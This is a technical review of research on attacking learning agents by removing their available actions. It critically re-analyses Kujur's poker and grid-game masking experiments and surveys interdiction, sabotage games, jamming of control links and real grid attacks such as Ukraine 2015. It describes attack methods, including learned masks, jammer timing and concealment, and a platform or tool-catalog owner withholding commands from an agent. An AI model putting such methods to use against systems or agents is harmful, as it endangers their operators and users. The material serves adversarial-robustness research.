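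The attacker's problem can be easy to solve even with a total budget. *Solving Min-Max Problems with Applications to Games* (2008) gives the example of a traveler who wants the narrowest road on the route to be as wide as possible. To hold the traveler to a width of at most $q$, the attacker has to break every route made up entirely of roads wider than $q$. Standard methods quickly find the fewest closures that do this, so the attacker can search for the lowest $q$ its budget allows. Shortest routes have no such simple test, because a route's length depends on all of its roads together.

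Some real cases can still be solved despite NP-hardness. Tanınmış and Sinnl (2021), in *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games*, developed an exact method for a broad class of interdiction problems. In one test, a company chose where to open facilities after a rival had ruled out some locations. The best version of the method solved all but 4 of 108 cases exactly and came within 3% of the optimum on the other 4. A leading general-purpose solver was still at least 54% from the optimum after an hour.

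### Victims that don't re-plan

The choice is easier if the victim doesn't respond to the removals. Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan (2009), in *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders*, give the example of bank robbers who don't know where the police have put roadblocks. In their model, an evader moves through a network with fixed probabilities, and the police try to maximize the chance of catching it. Finding the best roadblocks is still NP-hard, and *Evader Interdiction and Collateral Damage* (2011) extends the result to a single evader.

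But a simple greedy method does fairly well. It adds one roadblock at a time, always choosing the one that helps most given those already in place. Gutfraind and colleagues proved that this achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible chance of capture. The proof depends on diminishing returns (submodularity). A new roadblock helps less when others are already on the same routes, because they catch some of the evaders it would stop.

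The guarantee doesn't hold if the evader re-plans. *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010) describes a range of evaders between these extremes. As the evader gets closer to always taking the shortest route, the problem turns into ordinary shortest-path interdiction, which is hard even to approximate.

The guarantee also doesn't hold for masks, even for a victim that keeps its old policy. A roadblock can stop an evader altogether, but a victim that loses an action takes another one. If a state has two equally good actions and one bad one, removing either good action does no harm, but removing both leaves the victim worse off by the full difference in value between a good action and the bad one. The second removal then does more damage than the first, the opposite of diminishing returns.

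### When the defender removes the options

Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) apply interdiction to computer security. An intruder plans a series of actions, such as scanning a network, exploiting a weakness and copying a file. The defender removes some of these actions by patching software or changing the network. This reverses the usual roles, since the intruder is the victim of the mask.

They model this as a game in which the defender moves first and the intruder responds with its best remaining plan. Instead of a fixed budget, each security measure has a cost. The defender chooses a set of measures $S$ to maximize

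$$V^D(S; \pi(S)) - c(S)$$

where $\pi(S)$ is the intruder's best plan after those measures, $V^D$ is how well the defender does against that plan, and $c(S)$ is the total cost. In one of their examples, the best choice leaves a low-value target open, because protecting it would cost more than it is worth.

If a defender blocks a past attack, the intruder may still have another route to the same goal. When the outcome of each action is certain, one method builds up a list of possible attack plans. It finds the best measures against the plans on the list, then uses planning software to look for a good plan that gets around them. It adds this plan to the list and repeats.

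Random outcomes make the problem harder, because the intruder has to plan a response to each one. To avoid planning again for every combination of measures, Vorobeychik and Pritchard represent a removed action as a missing precondition in the starting situation, and train a single value function that covers many starting situations. The defender can then compare measures by looking up the value of the starting situation each one creates.

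They left open the case where the intruder can't fully see the state of the network. The defender's choices may then give away information or mislead the intruder about which weaknesses exist. When the defender didn't know the intruder's access or abilities, the earlier exact methods couldn't solve even small problems.

### When removed options stay removed

In a sabotage game, the attacker removes options during play, and each removal is permanent. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) describes the standard version. A runner trying to reach a goal in a network moves along one edge from its current position, then a demon deletes any edge in the network, and they keep taking turns. The demon can prepare far ahead by deleting edges the runner has not yet reached.

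The state of this game has to include every remaining edge as well as the runner's position. A network with 3 points and 3 edges has 24 states. With 30 edges, there are more than a billion possible sets of remaining edges. Blocking Wythoff Nim avoids this growth because each prohibition lasts only one move.

The permanence of removals matters less when the runner can't return to an earlier point. *Maker-Breaker Sabotage Game* (Jakovac, Klavžar and colleagues, 2026) studies a runner that tries to visit as many points as possible without using an edge twice. On a tree, which is a network without loops, the blocker can remove the edge to the most valuable branch each time the runner reaches a point. The runner therefore gets at most the value of the second-best branch, as in the equation for one removal per visit.

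To get far in a tree, the runner needs at least two good branches at each point, so the tree has to roughly double in size for every extra step. In a network of 31 points where every pair is connected, the runner can visit 30. If we keep only enough edges to form a tree, the runner can visit at most 5, whichever edges we keep.

Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2023), in *On the complexity of sabotage games for network security*, studied how the difficulty of finding a strategy for the traveler depends on the budget and on what the traveler can see. In their version, a saboteur moves around the network and disables points instead of edges. The table shows the difficulty in each case.

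| Saboteur's budget | What the traveler sees | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | All disabled points | Polynomial time |
| Fixed | No disabled points | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed | Disabled points nearby | EXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | Any of these | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. The hardest problems in each class are called complete. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution.

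A fixed budget helps by limiting the number of possible networks. With 50 points and at most two removals, there are 1,276 possible sets of disabled points. With no limit, there are $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion. But this only helps directly if the traveler can see which points are missing. Otherwise, it has to choose moves that work for every set consistent with what it has seen.

Who wins can also depend on whether the decision-maker can see which options were removed. In one of the paper's examples, a message has to reach a company's network while an intruder can disable one router. The sender has a strategy that always gets the message through if it can see which router is down, but otherwise no strategy can guarantee delivery.

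### Learning a mask

Kujur's attacker learns a mask by trial and error. The underlying problem has two levels:

$$\min_{\mathcal{M}} V_0(\pi^*_{\mathcal{M}}), \qquad \pi^*_{\mathcal{M}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi, \mathcal{M}\Big]$$

Given a mask $\mathcal{M}$, the victim looks for the policy $\pi^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ that earns the most reward (the inner level). The attacker looks for the mask within its budget that minimizes the resulting value $V_0$ (the outer level).

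To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to let the victim adapt fully to each mask before comparing it with another. Kujur instead alternates between the levels. The victim trains for 500 episodes under the current mask, then the attacker makes one REINFORCE update. This repeats for 20 to 25 rounds, or 10,000 to 12,500 episodes in total.

In small games, the attacker keeps a table with a score for removing each action in each information state, and removes the action with the highest score. In larger games, a neural network takes in features of the situation and either picks an action to remove or leaves the available actions unchanged. The network can apply what it learns in one information state to similar ones.

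This procedure may not find the best mask. The victim may still be adapting after 500 episodes, and in self-play the opponent is changing too, so the attacker may learn to exploit mistakes that the victim would later correct. For example, forcing the victim to fold a king does harm only until it learns to avoid that decision.

Kujur enforces the budget by training the attacker as though it could mask every state, then keeping only the $k$ states where it is most confident about which action to remove. This can also cause problems, because that confidence doesn't measure how much the removal matters. In the mask learned for all of Kuhn poker, the two most confident removals force the victim to pass with a jack and then call a bet with it. Together they cost an equilibrium player 1/6 of a chip per hand, while the two removals that force the victim to pass and then fold with a king cost 11/18.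 This may partly explain why random removal did more damage than the learned mask when the budget was four states.

A greedy attacker would add one masked state at a time. Kujur suggests ranking states by reach probability times value gap, but claims no general guarantee. Better estimates alone wouldn't provide one, as shown by a greedy attacker in Kuhn poker with the exact equilibrium costs and a budget of two.

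The attacker starts with the most damaging single removal, which forces the victim to bet with a jack and costs it 2/9 of a chip per hand. The best second removal forces the victim to pass with a king at the opening. The opponent responds by calling every bet with a queen and, after a pass, bluffing with a third of its jacks. Over the six possible deals, the victim loses 4 chips with the jack and 2/3 of a chip with the queen, and wins 7/3 chips with the king. Together, the two removals cost the victim 1/3 of a chip per hand.

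The most harmful pair is the two king removals, at 11/18, but the greedy attacker never starts with either because neither does any harm on its own.

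## What experiments on game-playing agents found

Kujur trained attackers against agents in five sizes of poker and two grid games. The learned masks hurt the victim in all seven games, usually more than random removals did. Kujur also concludes that the attacker's advantage grows with the size of the game and that victims don't recover, but the evidence for these two conclusions is weaker.

### Larger and larger poker games

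The main experiment uses Leduc poker and three enlarged versions of it. Each player gets a private card and bets, then a public card appears and they bet again. The ordinary deck has two copies of each of three ranks, and the larger decks have 5, 10 and 20 ranks.

The victim was a DQN agent that trained for 20,000 hands without a mask (30,000 in the largest game), then played another 10,000 to 12,500 while a second neural network learned which actions to remove. The same DQN network played both seats, but the mask applied only to the first player. Kujur ran each experiment five times with different random seeds. The rewards below are average chips per hand, and the last two columns compare the learned mask with a random one.

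| Ranks | Victim's information states | No mask | Random mask | Learned mask | Ratio of rewards | Ratio of losses from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 ± 0.47 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 ± 0.23 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 ± 0.23 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 ± 0.15 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The learned mask did far more damage than the random one at every game size. When we subtract the small loss that the victim suffers without any mask, the ratio of the damage done by the two masks jumps between the two smallest games and then stays roughly level. Kujur uses the ratio of rewards, which includes that loss and rises steadily from 2.2 to 4.8, as evidence that the attacker's advantage grows with the size of the game.

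The gap between learned and random removal widened from the first game to the second mainly because random removal became less harmful. Its damage fell from 1.07 to 0.45 chips per hand, while the damage from learned removal rose only slightly, from 2.47 to 2.59. It isn't clear why random removal did so much less damage in the second game.

Kujur also fits a line to the four ratios, with a slope of 1.56 and a correlation of 0.79. This slope and correlation match the last column of the table, although the paper reports the other ratios. If there were no real trend, four points would show a correlation at least that strong about a fifth of the time. Kujur calls this an empirical trend, not a scaling law, but even the trend depends on the smallest game.

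The stakes may also differ between the games. In ordinary Leduc poker, a player can lose at most 13 chips: an ante of 1, two bets of 2 and two bets of 4. Adding ranks to the deck doesn't change that limit, but Kujur lists maximum losses of 17, 21 and 41 chips for the larger games without explaining why. If those limits reflect larger bets, the victim's loss under the learned mask falls from 20% of the maximum in the smallest game to 7% in the largest.

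A first player who always checks, and folds to any bet, never loses more than the 1-chip ante. A victim that loses 2.5 to 3 chips per hand must therefore keep putting chips into the pot, and the obvious way to force this is to remove "fold". A mask that removes "fold" everywhere would be a useful comparison because it needs no training. The fixed mask that Kujur examined in Leduc poker removes "raise" instead.

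### Which states, or which actions?

The learned and random masks in the main experiment could differ in how many states they covered. Kujur therefore ran a control in which the random mask covered as many information states as the learned one. The victim was a tabular Q-learner playing ordinary Leduc poker. It averaged −2.32 ± 0.36 under the learned mask and −1.03 ± 0.24 under the random one, so coverage alone doesn't explain the attacker's advantage.

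Kujur concludes that the attacker's choice of states is what matters, but the masks probably differed mainly in which action they removed. Each mask covered an average of 64.8 states, which is more than the "about 50" that the paper gives for the whole game. In another test of Q-learners in Leduc poker, the victims encountered between 71 and 74 states. If the same was true here, both masks covered nearly the whole game. Two sets of 65 states out of 74 must share at least 56, so the masks can't have differed much in which states they covered.

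In that other test, the random mask affected 76% of the victim's decisions and the learned mask only 66%. This is further evidence that the attacker learned something useful, but it probably learned more about which option to remove than about which decisions to target.

An experimenter could test separately how well the learned mask chooses states and how well it chooses which action to remove. One test would keep the mask's states and remove a random action in each, and the other would pick states at random and let the mask choose the action.

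### Other victims, and how well they played

Kujur also tested three learners that store their policies or values in tables, with five runs each:

| Game and victim | No mask | Learned mask | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, Q-learning | −0.05 | −0.98 | 0.93 |
| Kuhn, PPO | −0.05 | −0.85 | 0.80 |
| Kuhn, NFSP | +0.12 | −0.45 | 0.57 |
| Leduc, Q-learning | +0.05 | −3.50 | 3.55 |
| Leduc, PPO | −0.08 | −3.32 | 3.24 |
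| Leduc, NFSP | −0.01 | −1.58 | 1.57 |

All six victims did much worse under the mask. Kujur says they fell to comparable levels, but NFSP lost less than half as much as the others in Leduc poker. A version of NFSP with neural networks, playing with the five-rank deck, fell from −0.13 to −1.89 under the learned mask and to −0.89 under a random one. The learned mask caused 2.3 times as large a drop as the random one, compared with 5.8 times for the DQN victim in the same game.

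NFSP may be a more robust victim, but these results can't establish that, because the opponent uses the same algorithm. The victim will also lose less if an NFSP opponent is slower to exploit the missing options. This must be part of the explanation in Kuhn poker, where the full mask forces the victim's every move. The victim's algorithm can't affect its play there, so only the choice of mask and the opponent's skill can make a difference.

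The results also vary a lot between experiments that look alike. A tabular Q-learner under a learned mask in Leduc poker averaged −3.50 in the table above, −2.65 in a test of when the mask appears, −2.32 in the equal-coverage control and −2.30 in a test of what the attacker needs to see. Kujur also describes the learning curve of a single run in this setting, which ended with the victim averaging only −0.40. Kujur doesn't explain the gap. It is therefore safer to compare results within one experiment than across experiments.

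In Kujur's Leduc poker experiments, the victim lost less under attack when each player had its own DQN network, averaging −1.53 ± 0.48 compared with −2.57 when the players shared one. Kujur takes this as a sign that the collapse isn't a side effect of sharing, but some of it may be, since the loss shrank by about 40%. There is no random-mask result for separate networks, and the shared network's random-mask result of −1.17 falls within the range for learned removal with separate networks. Separating the players made no difference to the Q-learners, as expected, because a table already has separate entries for the two players' information states.

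The victims' unmasked scores are close to zero, but two equally bad players would also break even against each other, so these scores don't measure how well the victims played. A better measure is exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent would win from an agent when playing each seat half the time. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026), a companion paper, calculated this for a Q-learner in Leduc poker and found that a perfect opponent would win 1.63 chips per hand even before any actions were removed. Heinrich and Silver reduced exploitability to 0.06 in the same game using NFSP.

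Heinrich and Silver also suggest that DQN does badly in poker because its experience covers a narrow range of situations. It learns only from hands that it plays with the actions it currently rates highest, plus some exploration. A mask that removes the highest-rated action takes such a victim into situations where it has had little practice.

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) trained and tested agents more thoroughly than Kujur did. They tried 50 settings for each combination of algorithm and game, then retested the best five with ten new seeds each. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and they measured exploitability exactly. In Kujur's largest experiment, the victim had 30,000 hands to learn a game with 5,531 information states, or about five hands per state. It is not known whether a well-trained agent would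 lose as much under a mask.

### Two grid games

The first grid game has no hidden information. The victim tries to reach a goal on a 5×5 grid while a predator tries to intercept it. Both can move in four directions or stay put.

| Mask | Victim's average reward |
|---|---|
| None | +0.70 ± 0.01 |
| Random, each action removed 30% of the time | +0.04 ± 0.18 |
| Always remove "up" | +0.71 ± 0.10 |
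| Learned | −0.58 ± 0.03 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that it matters which actions are removed. Always removing "up" did no harm, because the victim could take another route. The learned mask lowered the victim's score by 1.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, about twice as much as the random mask did, and the ranges for the two masks are far apart.

The grid's layout helps the attacker, who can make the goal unreachable just by removing the move into it from each neighboring square. This takes one removal per state. The victim can then do no better than avoid the predator. A random mask with the same number of removals would usually leave a way in. Kujur doesn't describe the learned mask, so we can't tell whether it sealed off the goal. The game has only 149 states and everything is visible, so it would be easy to calculate the most damaging mask and compare it with the learned one.

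In the second game, two agents compete to collect four resources on a 4×4 grid. The learned mask lowered the victim's result by 0.13 and the random mask lowered it by 0.10, but always removing "up" raised it by 0.32. Kujur attributes the attack's small effect to a lack of critical states to target, and argues from the result for "up" that only targeted removal does consistent harm.

Neither conclusion is reliable. Removing "up" shifted the result more than twice as much as the attack did, and in the wrong direction, so a mask's effect on how well the agents learn can exceed the effect the experiment was meant to measure. Kujur gives no uncertainty ranges for this game, and a gap of 0.03 between learned and random removal is tiny on a scale from −4 to 4. The attacker also had only 20 to 25 updates to learn about a game with 18,604 states.

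### Opponents that adapt

Kujur reports that self-play makes the attack more damaging. In Kuhn poker, the victim averaged −0.975 ± 0.09 when its opponent kept learning and −0.841 ± 0.36 when the opponent was a frozen copy. The second range, −1.20 to −0.48, includes all of the first, so this comparison can't establish a difference.

The companion paper has better evidence. Halfway through 20,000 hands of training in Kuhn poker, Kujur removed "bet" from all of the first player's decisions, without using a learned attacker. The first player could then only pass, and had to fold if the opponent bet. It averaged −0.926 against an opponent that kept learning and −0.228 against one that kept its equilibrium policy.

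We can work out both figures from the rules:

- A learning opponent discovers that it should always bet, which wins 1 chip every time. But it also makes a random move 15% of the time, so it passes by accident in 7.5% of hands. Those hands go to a showdown, where the victim breaks even on average. The victim's expected result is −0.925.
- The equilibrium opponent bets after only some passes. Against it, the victim loses 2/9 of a chip per hand, or about 0.222.

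With random moves 5% or 30% of the time, the first calculation gives −0.975 and −0.85. Kujur measured −0.976 and −0.853.

The extra loss comes entirely from the opponent learning to exploit the victim, because the victim has no decisions left to adjust. Kujur instead attributes the loss to co-adaptation, in which both players keep adjusting to each other.

The same reasoning casts doubt on another of the companion paper's findings. Victims trained with PPO and REINFORCE averaged −0.500 under the same mask, and Kujur suggests that their softmax policies partly protected them. But the mask leaves the victim only one action at every decision, so a softmax policy can't protect it. The victim would average exactly −0.5 against an opponent that flipped a coin after every pass, so the opponent had most likely barely learned anything.

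In another experiment, the agents learned against a collection of saved policies, a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The victim averaged −0.275 with three saved policies, −0.418 with five and −0.598 with fifteen. Kujur describes this as an improvement with larger collections, but the victim's losses grew.

The companion paper's main claim is that there is a threshold, with even one real decision being enough to prevent a collapse. When Kujur removed "bet" only from the opening move, the victim could still choose between calling and folding later, and it averaged −0.065, close to the equilibrium value.

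But never opening with a bet is part of an equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker, so this mask would cost a skilled player nothing, however many decisions it left. The pair of removals that makes a player pass and then fold with a king is a counterexample to the general claim. It leaves real choices with the jack and the queen but costs the player 11/18 of a chip per hand, as calculated earlier.

Results in other games also depend on which action is removed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, removing "cooperate" did not cause a collapse, since the equilibrium is to defect. In a cooperative game where two agents try to match a target, restricting one of them to a single action lowered the average score only from 1.57 to 1.44. The other agent had no reason to exploit the limitation.

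*A Minimal Decision Capacity Threshold Prevents Catastrophic Exploitation in Self-Play RL*, listed at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, describes nearly the same experiment. It has five runs and almost identical results in Kuhn poker, with −0.93 when "bet" is missing everywhere and −0.07 when one decision is left. The corresponding figures in Leduc poker are −0.31 and −0.10. The paper looks like another version of the same work. No independent replication of the learned attack seems to have appeared by December 2026.

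Kujur also tested whether a mask trained against one victim works on others. In Kuhn poker, a transferred mask brought new victims down to −1.032 ± 0.009, while masks trained separately for each victim reached only −0.872 ± 0.134. This is weak evidence of transfer because the full mask forces every move, so all victims play identically under it. The −1.032 is also very close to the −1.04 that the previously calculated mask would give against an opponent that makes random moves 15% of the time. A mask that leaves some choices would be a better test, because victims could respond to it differently.

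### Limited budgets

Kujur's comparison of budgets in Kuhn poker uses ten runs at each level:

| Information states masked | Learned mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 ± 0.07 | −0.02 ± 0.07 |
| 1 | −0.21 ± 0.07 | −0.02 ± 0.07 |
| 2 | −0.24 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.25 ± 0.04 | −0.21 ± 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.28 ± 0.04 | −0.41 ± 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.72 ± 0.21 | −0.66 ± 0.01 |
| 6 | −0.98 ± 0.07 | −0.92 ± 0.00 |

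The learned mask did clearly more damage than the random mask at one or two states, and a single well-chosen removal did as much damage as three random ones. The advantage nearly disappeared at three states, and at four the random mask did more damage. At five and six, the two were hard to tell apart.

With all six states masked, the ten random runs gave almost exactly the same reward, which is strange. Choosing at random which action to remove in each state should give very different results from run to run, since against a perfect opponent some full masks cost the victim only 1/6 of a chip per hand and others cost it 4/3. But removing "bet" everywhere gives −0.926 every time, as in the companion paper. The "random" mask may therefore have picked states at random and always removed the same action in them. If so, this experiment compares learned removals with a fixed rule, which did surprisingly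 well.

Kujur uses the same runs to argue that the attack works by reducing CAC_w, the average number of real decisions left per hand. The evidence is that the victim's reward has a correlation of 0.77 with CAC_w and 0.81 with CAC_v.

Almost any measure of how much the attacker removed would do well on this test, because masking more states both lowers CAC_w and hurts the victim. The number of masked states alone has a correlation of −0.93 with the 14 average rewards in the table. Averages produce stronger correlations than individual runs, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Kujur's. Comparing masks of the same size would be more informative. At three states, the learned mask left a CAC_w of 0.68 and the random one left 0.37, but the victim did about equally badly under both.

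The measure has a bigger problem outside Kuhn poker, because most masks in those games leave the victim at least two options and so don't directly lower CAC_w. In the predator game, the learned mask removed one of five actions and turned a good result into a bad one, although the victim still had a choice at almost every step. CAC_w might even have gone up if the mask kept the victim wandering for longer.

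Kujur tested CAC_v more directly by building a mask from it. The mask removed the victim's best action in the three states where the reach probability times the estimated value gap was largest. The victim averaged −0.29 ± 0.09 under this mask, compared with −0.22 ± 0.02 under a learned mask and −0.19 ± 0.06 under a random one. The order matches Kujur's prediction, but the ranges overlap.

### Can the victim recover?

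Kujur reports that victims don't recover with more training. In Leduc poker with five ranks, an NFSP victim played another 15,000 hands after the attacker had settled on a mask. Its average moved between −1.2 and −2.1 with no upward trend.

The Q-learning experiment on the timing of the mask in ordinary Leduc poker, mentioned earlier, also included victims that retrained from scratch:

| When the mask was present | Victim's average reward |
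|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Only at evaluation | −0.58 ± 0.18 |
| During continued training and evaluation | −2.65 ± 0.30 |
| During retraining from scratch and evaluation | −2.71 ± 0.26 |

The retrained victim retained nothing from the full game, yet it did just as badly as the one that continued training, so an outdated policy doesn't explain the large loss. The loss appears whenever both players learn under the mask for long enough.

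Kujur calls this a long-run failure to adapt, but a victim can also stop improving because it is already doing as well as the mask allows. In Kuhn poker under a full mask, the victim can't change anything, so "no recovery" is true by definition. The mask also doesn't have to do lasting damage. In the companion paper, Kujur restored the missing "bet" after 5,000 hands, and the victim's average rose from −0.927 to −0.025. The recovery took about four hands.

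Solving the masked game exactly would separate these explanations. Let $v$ be the victim's equilibrium value in the full game, $v_{\mathcal{M}}$ its equilibrium value when both players know about the mask $\mathcal{M}$, and $r$ the reward it actually gets. The total loss splits into two parts:

$$v - r = (v - v_{\mathcal{M}}) + (v_{\mathcal{M}} - r)$$

The first part is unavoidable against a skilled opponent. The second depends on how well the two agents learned. It is positive if the victim loses more from its mistakes than the opponent does from its own, and negative if the victim loses less.

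For the full mask that the attacker learned in Kuhn poker, $v$ is −1/18, $v_{\mathcal{M}}$ is −7/6 and $r$ is −0.98. The unavoidable part of the victim's loss, $v - v_{\mathcal{M}}$, is 1.11, and the rest, $v_{\mathcal{M}} - r$, is −0.19, so no training method could have helped the victim against a good opponent.

Nobody has published $v_{\mathcal{M}}$, the value of the masked game, for the Leduc masks. The full game is worth −0.087, so the retrained victim's total loss is about 2.62 chips per hand. If the masked game is worth −2.5, nearly all of that loss is unavoidable, and the victim had learned to play well with its remaining actions. If it is worth −0.5, most of the loss comes from poor learning, and a better algorithm could recover about 2.2 chips per hand. Poor learning is a serious possibility because a perfect opponent could win 1.63 chips per hand from a similar Q-learner even when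 that learner had all its actions.

The loss from masking could have been calculated with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard method for solving such games. CFR repeatedly works out how much better each action would have done in each information state and shifts play toward the better ones. The average policy converges to an equilibrium. To solve a masked game, we would only have to give the algorithm the shortened lists of actions. Kujur notes that CFR would need retraining on the masked game, but treats this as a question of defense and doesn't use it to measure the loss.

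Kujur had already run CFR on ordinary Leduc poker, which has 288 information states counting both players, and on a dice game with 24,576. The largest poker game in the attack experiments has 5,531 information states for the victim. Rudolph and colleagues had already released code that calculates exact exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for games with 6 to 27 million information states. Similar code for the masked games would also let an experimenter measure how much a perfect opponent would win from each trained victim, and so how much of the victim's result depended on its opponent's mistakes.

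## Who could remove options from a real system

Kujur's attacker is part of the software that runs the game. It knows everything the victim knows and edits the list of actions before the victim chooses. Kujur calls this assumption "intentionally strong". Outside a simulation, an attacker needs a way to make an action unavailable and enough knowledge of the victim's situation to choose a harmful moment. It also needs a reason to only remove options, because an attacker with that much access may be able to control the victim's actions directly.

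### How much the attacker has to see

Kujur tested how much knowledge the attack requires, using a tabular Q-learner in Leduc poker. Two learned attackers saw the public card and the betting, but only one also saw the victim's private card.

| Attacker | Victim's average reward |
|---|---|
| None | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Random mask | −0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Learned, public information only | −1.71 ± 0.58 |
| Learned, with the private card | −2.30 ± 0.39 |

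The attacker that couldn't see the private card did about three quarters as much damage as the one that could, measured from the unmasked result. The ranges for the two overlap, so the test doesn't establish how much seeing the card helps, but both did more damage than the random mask. In a separate count, the attacker that saw the card masked 66% of the victim's decisions, compared with 79% for the other, so seeing the card also meant the attack needed less masking.

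An attacker that can't see the card has to remove the same action whatever the victim holds. In Kuhn poker, we can calculate exactly how much this limits it. The attacker would know only whether the victim was opening or answering a bet, which leaves nine possible masks. The worst one removes "bet" from both decisions, so the victim loses a chip every hand to an opponent that always bets. None of the other eight brings the victim's equilibrium value below −1/3. An attacker that sees the card can bring it down to −4/3. The unmasked game is worth −1/18, so the attacker without the card can do 17/23, or 74%, of the damage. (The close match with Leduc poker is a coincidence.)

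Some information relevant to real systems is also public. For example, anyone can look up the weather and the demand for electricity, and both affect which commands a power grid operator is likely to need.

### A platform that supplies the list

The closest real counterpart to Kujur's attacker is a company that runs the platform an agent acts on. Suppose a trading program sends its orders through an exchange's software. The exchange could withdraw the "cancel order" command from that one client whenever prices moved against the client. It would know the client's open orders, so it could time the withdrawal precisely. Whoever maintains a language-model agent's tool catalog is in a similar position.

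The program might not detect the missing command, but if it had the exchange's rules or could check that other clients still had the command, it would at least detect that something was wrong.

An exchange could also falsify prices or place orders in the client's name, but this would create false records that the client could compare with its own. A missing command looks more like maintenance, which is a plausible reason to remove options instead. However, the trading example is hypothetical, and the experimental evidence for this setting consists of Kujur's simulations.

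### Jammed commands

In many systems, a program called the controller sends commands over a network to a machine or process, called the plant. Srikant and Chatterjee's *A jammer's perspective of reachability and LQ optimal control* (2016) studies a jammer that can sporadically turn off the control signal, and describes this as a standard model of denial-of-service attacks.

Jamming the command link takes effect after the controller has chosen an action, so strictly speaking it is action replacement. The replacement is whatever the plant does when no command arrives. If the controller knows the link is down, it effectively has only one option.

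The harm depends heavily on what the plant does when a command is blocked. Suppose the plant doubles its error at each step, then adds the controller's command. When the error is 1, the controller sends −2, bringing the error to 0. The attacker then blocks the next three commands. If the plant treats a blocked command as zero, the error stays at 0. If it repeats the last command it received, the error goes to −2, then −6, then −14. When blocked commands count as zero, the attacker does more harm by waiting until the error is large, because blocking a correction then leaves a larger error to double.

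*Controller-jammer game models of Denial of Service in control systems* (Ugrinovskii and Langbort, 2017) treats a blocked command as zero. It describes an earlier result in which the best jammer dropped commands exactly when the plant's state crossed certain thresholds. This targets removal by state, but the pattern reveals the jammer, because a merely unreliable link doesn't drop commands that way.

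Ugrinovskii and Langbort then worked out how a jammer could hide. Their jammer blocks commands indirectly, by choosing which of several unreliable links carries each one. For example, it might reroute a command through a worse part of the network. The link then passes or loses the command at random. They found conditions under which the jammer does best, in some states of the plant, by choosing at random between two options. The controller should respond by planning for the resulting loss rate, but it is likely to plan for the wrong one because it doesn't know the rate, or even that there is an attack. The exact results cover a single step. The jammer can repeat the one-step strategy over a longer period, but that may not be the best plan. The model also assumes that the jammer sees the plant's state and the command before it acts.

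*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) instead trains a jammer by reinforcement learning. The jammer keeps choosing how long to block the link, and while the link is blocked, the plant repeats the last command that arrived. The jammer gains a point if the plant moves further from its balanced state and loses one if it doesn't. It also gets a reward that grows with the plant's distance from balance and a bonus for a crash, but is penalized for jamming a lot.

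The designers allowed jams that do no immediate harm because the jammer sometimes has to block a command near the balanced state to push the plant out of that state later. The two king removals in Kuhn poker are similar, since each is harmless without the other.

Much of the research on when to jam concerns the link that carries a sensor's reports to the controller. Blocking this link is an attack on observations, because the controller keeps all its options but has old information. The results still show how an attacker who can jam only some of the time might choose when to do it.

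Qin, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network*, consider a jammer that tries to maximize the error in a receiver's estimate at one chosen time. Each report that gets through resets the error, so only the unbroken run of lost reports leading up to that time matters. If the chosen time is step 10 and the jammer has enough energy for three attacks, it should attack at steps 8, 9 and 10.

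The jammer must also choose how much power to use, since a stronger signal blocks more reliably but uses up its energy sooner. Qin and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, it should make as many attacks as its energy allows, at the highest power that still permits that number. For example, with 10 units of energy and a minimum of 1.8 per attack, it can attack at most five times, so it should spend 2 units on each. If it can learn in real time which reports arrived, it can adjust its power as it goes.

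An attacker that cares about the long-run average does better to wait before attacking. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attacks Against Status Updating* (Kriouile, Assaad and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker that uses energy each time it tries to jam a report. The receiver's information gets older whenever a report fails to arrive, which sometimes happens without an attack. The best policy is to do nothing until the information is old enough, then jam at every step until a report gets through.

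These scheduling results are theoretical. They also apply only partly to commands, because a delayed command may arrive too late to prevent a crash, whereas a fresh report can still correct an old estimate.

### Industrial control systems

Removal has actually happened in power plants, electricity grids and water systems. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, has a section on industrial control systems with separate terms for several kinds of harm to their operators:

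| MITRE's term | What happens | Closest attack on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of control | Operators temporarily can't adjust the process | Removal |
| Loss of control | Operators can't issue commands even after the interference stops | Removal |
| Denial of view | Operators temporarily can't see the state of the process | Observation attack |
| Manipulation of view | Operators receive false reports | Observation attack |
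| Manipulation of control | The attacker changes how the process runs | Action replacement |

The entry on *Denial of Control* (MITRE ATT&CK, 2020) includes a 2017 incident in Dallas, where someone set off the city's warning sirens and officials couldn't turn them off from their headquarters. Another example is the December 2015 attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors, in which the attackers both removed options and forged commands.

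Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the Ukrainian attack. The attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. At two of the companies, they did this by taking over operators' workstations. Staff saw the cursor moving, but their own mice and keyboards had no effect. When staff at one company disabled the administrator account the attackers were using, the attackers switched to another.

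The attackers also installed corrupt firmware on the converters that connected the control centers to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers remotely. The companies restored power in about six hours by sending engineers to the substations, but they were still operating the breakers by hand more than two months later.

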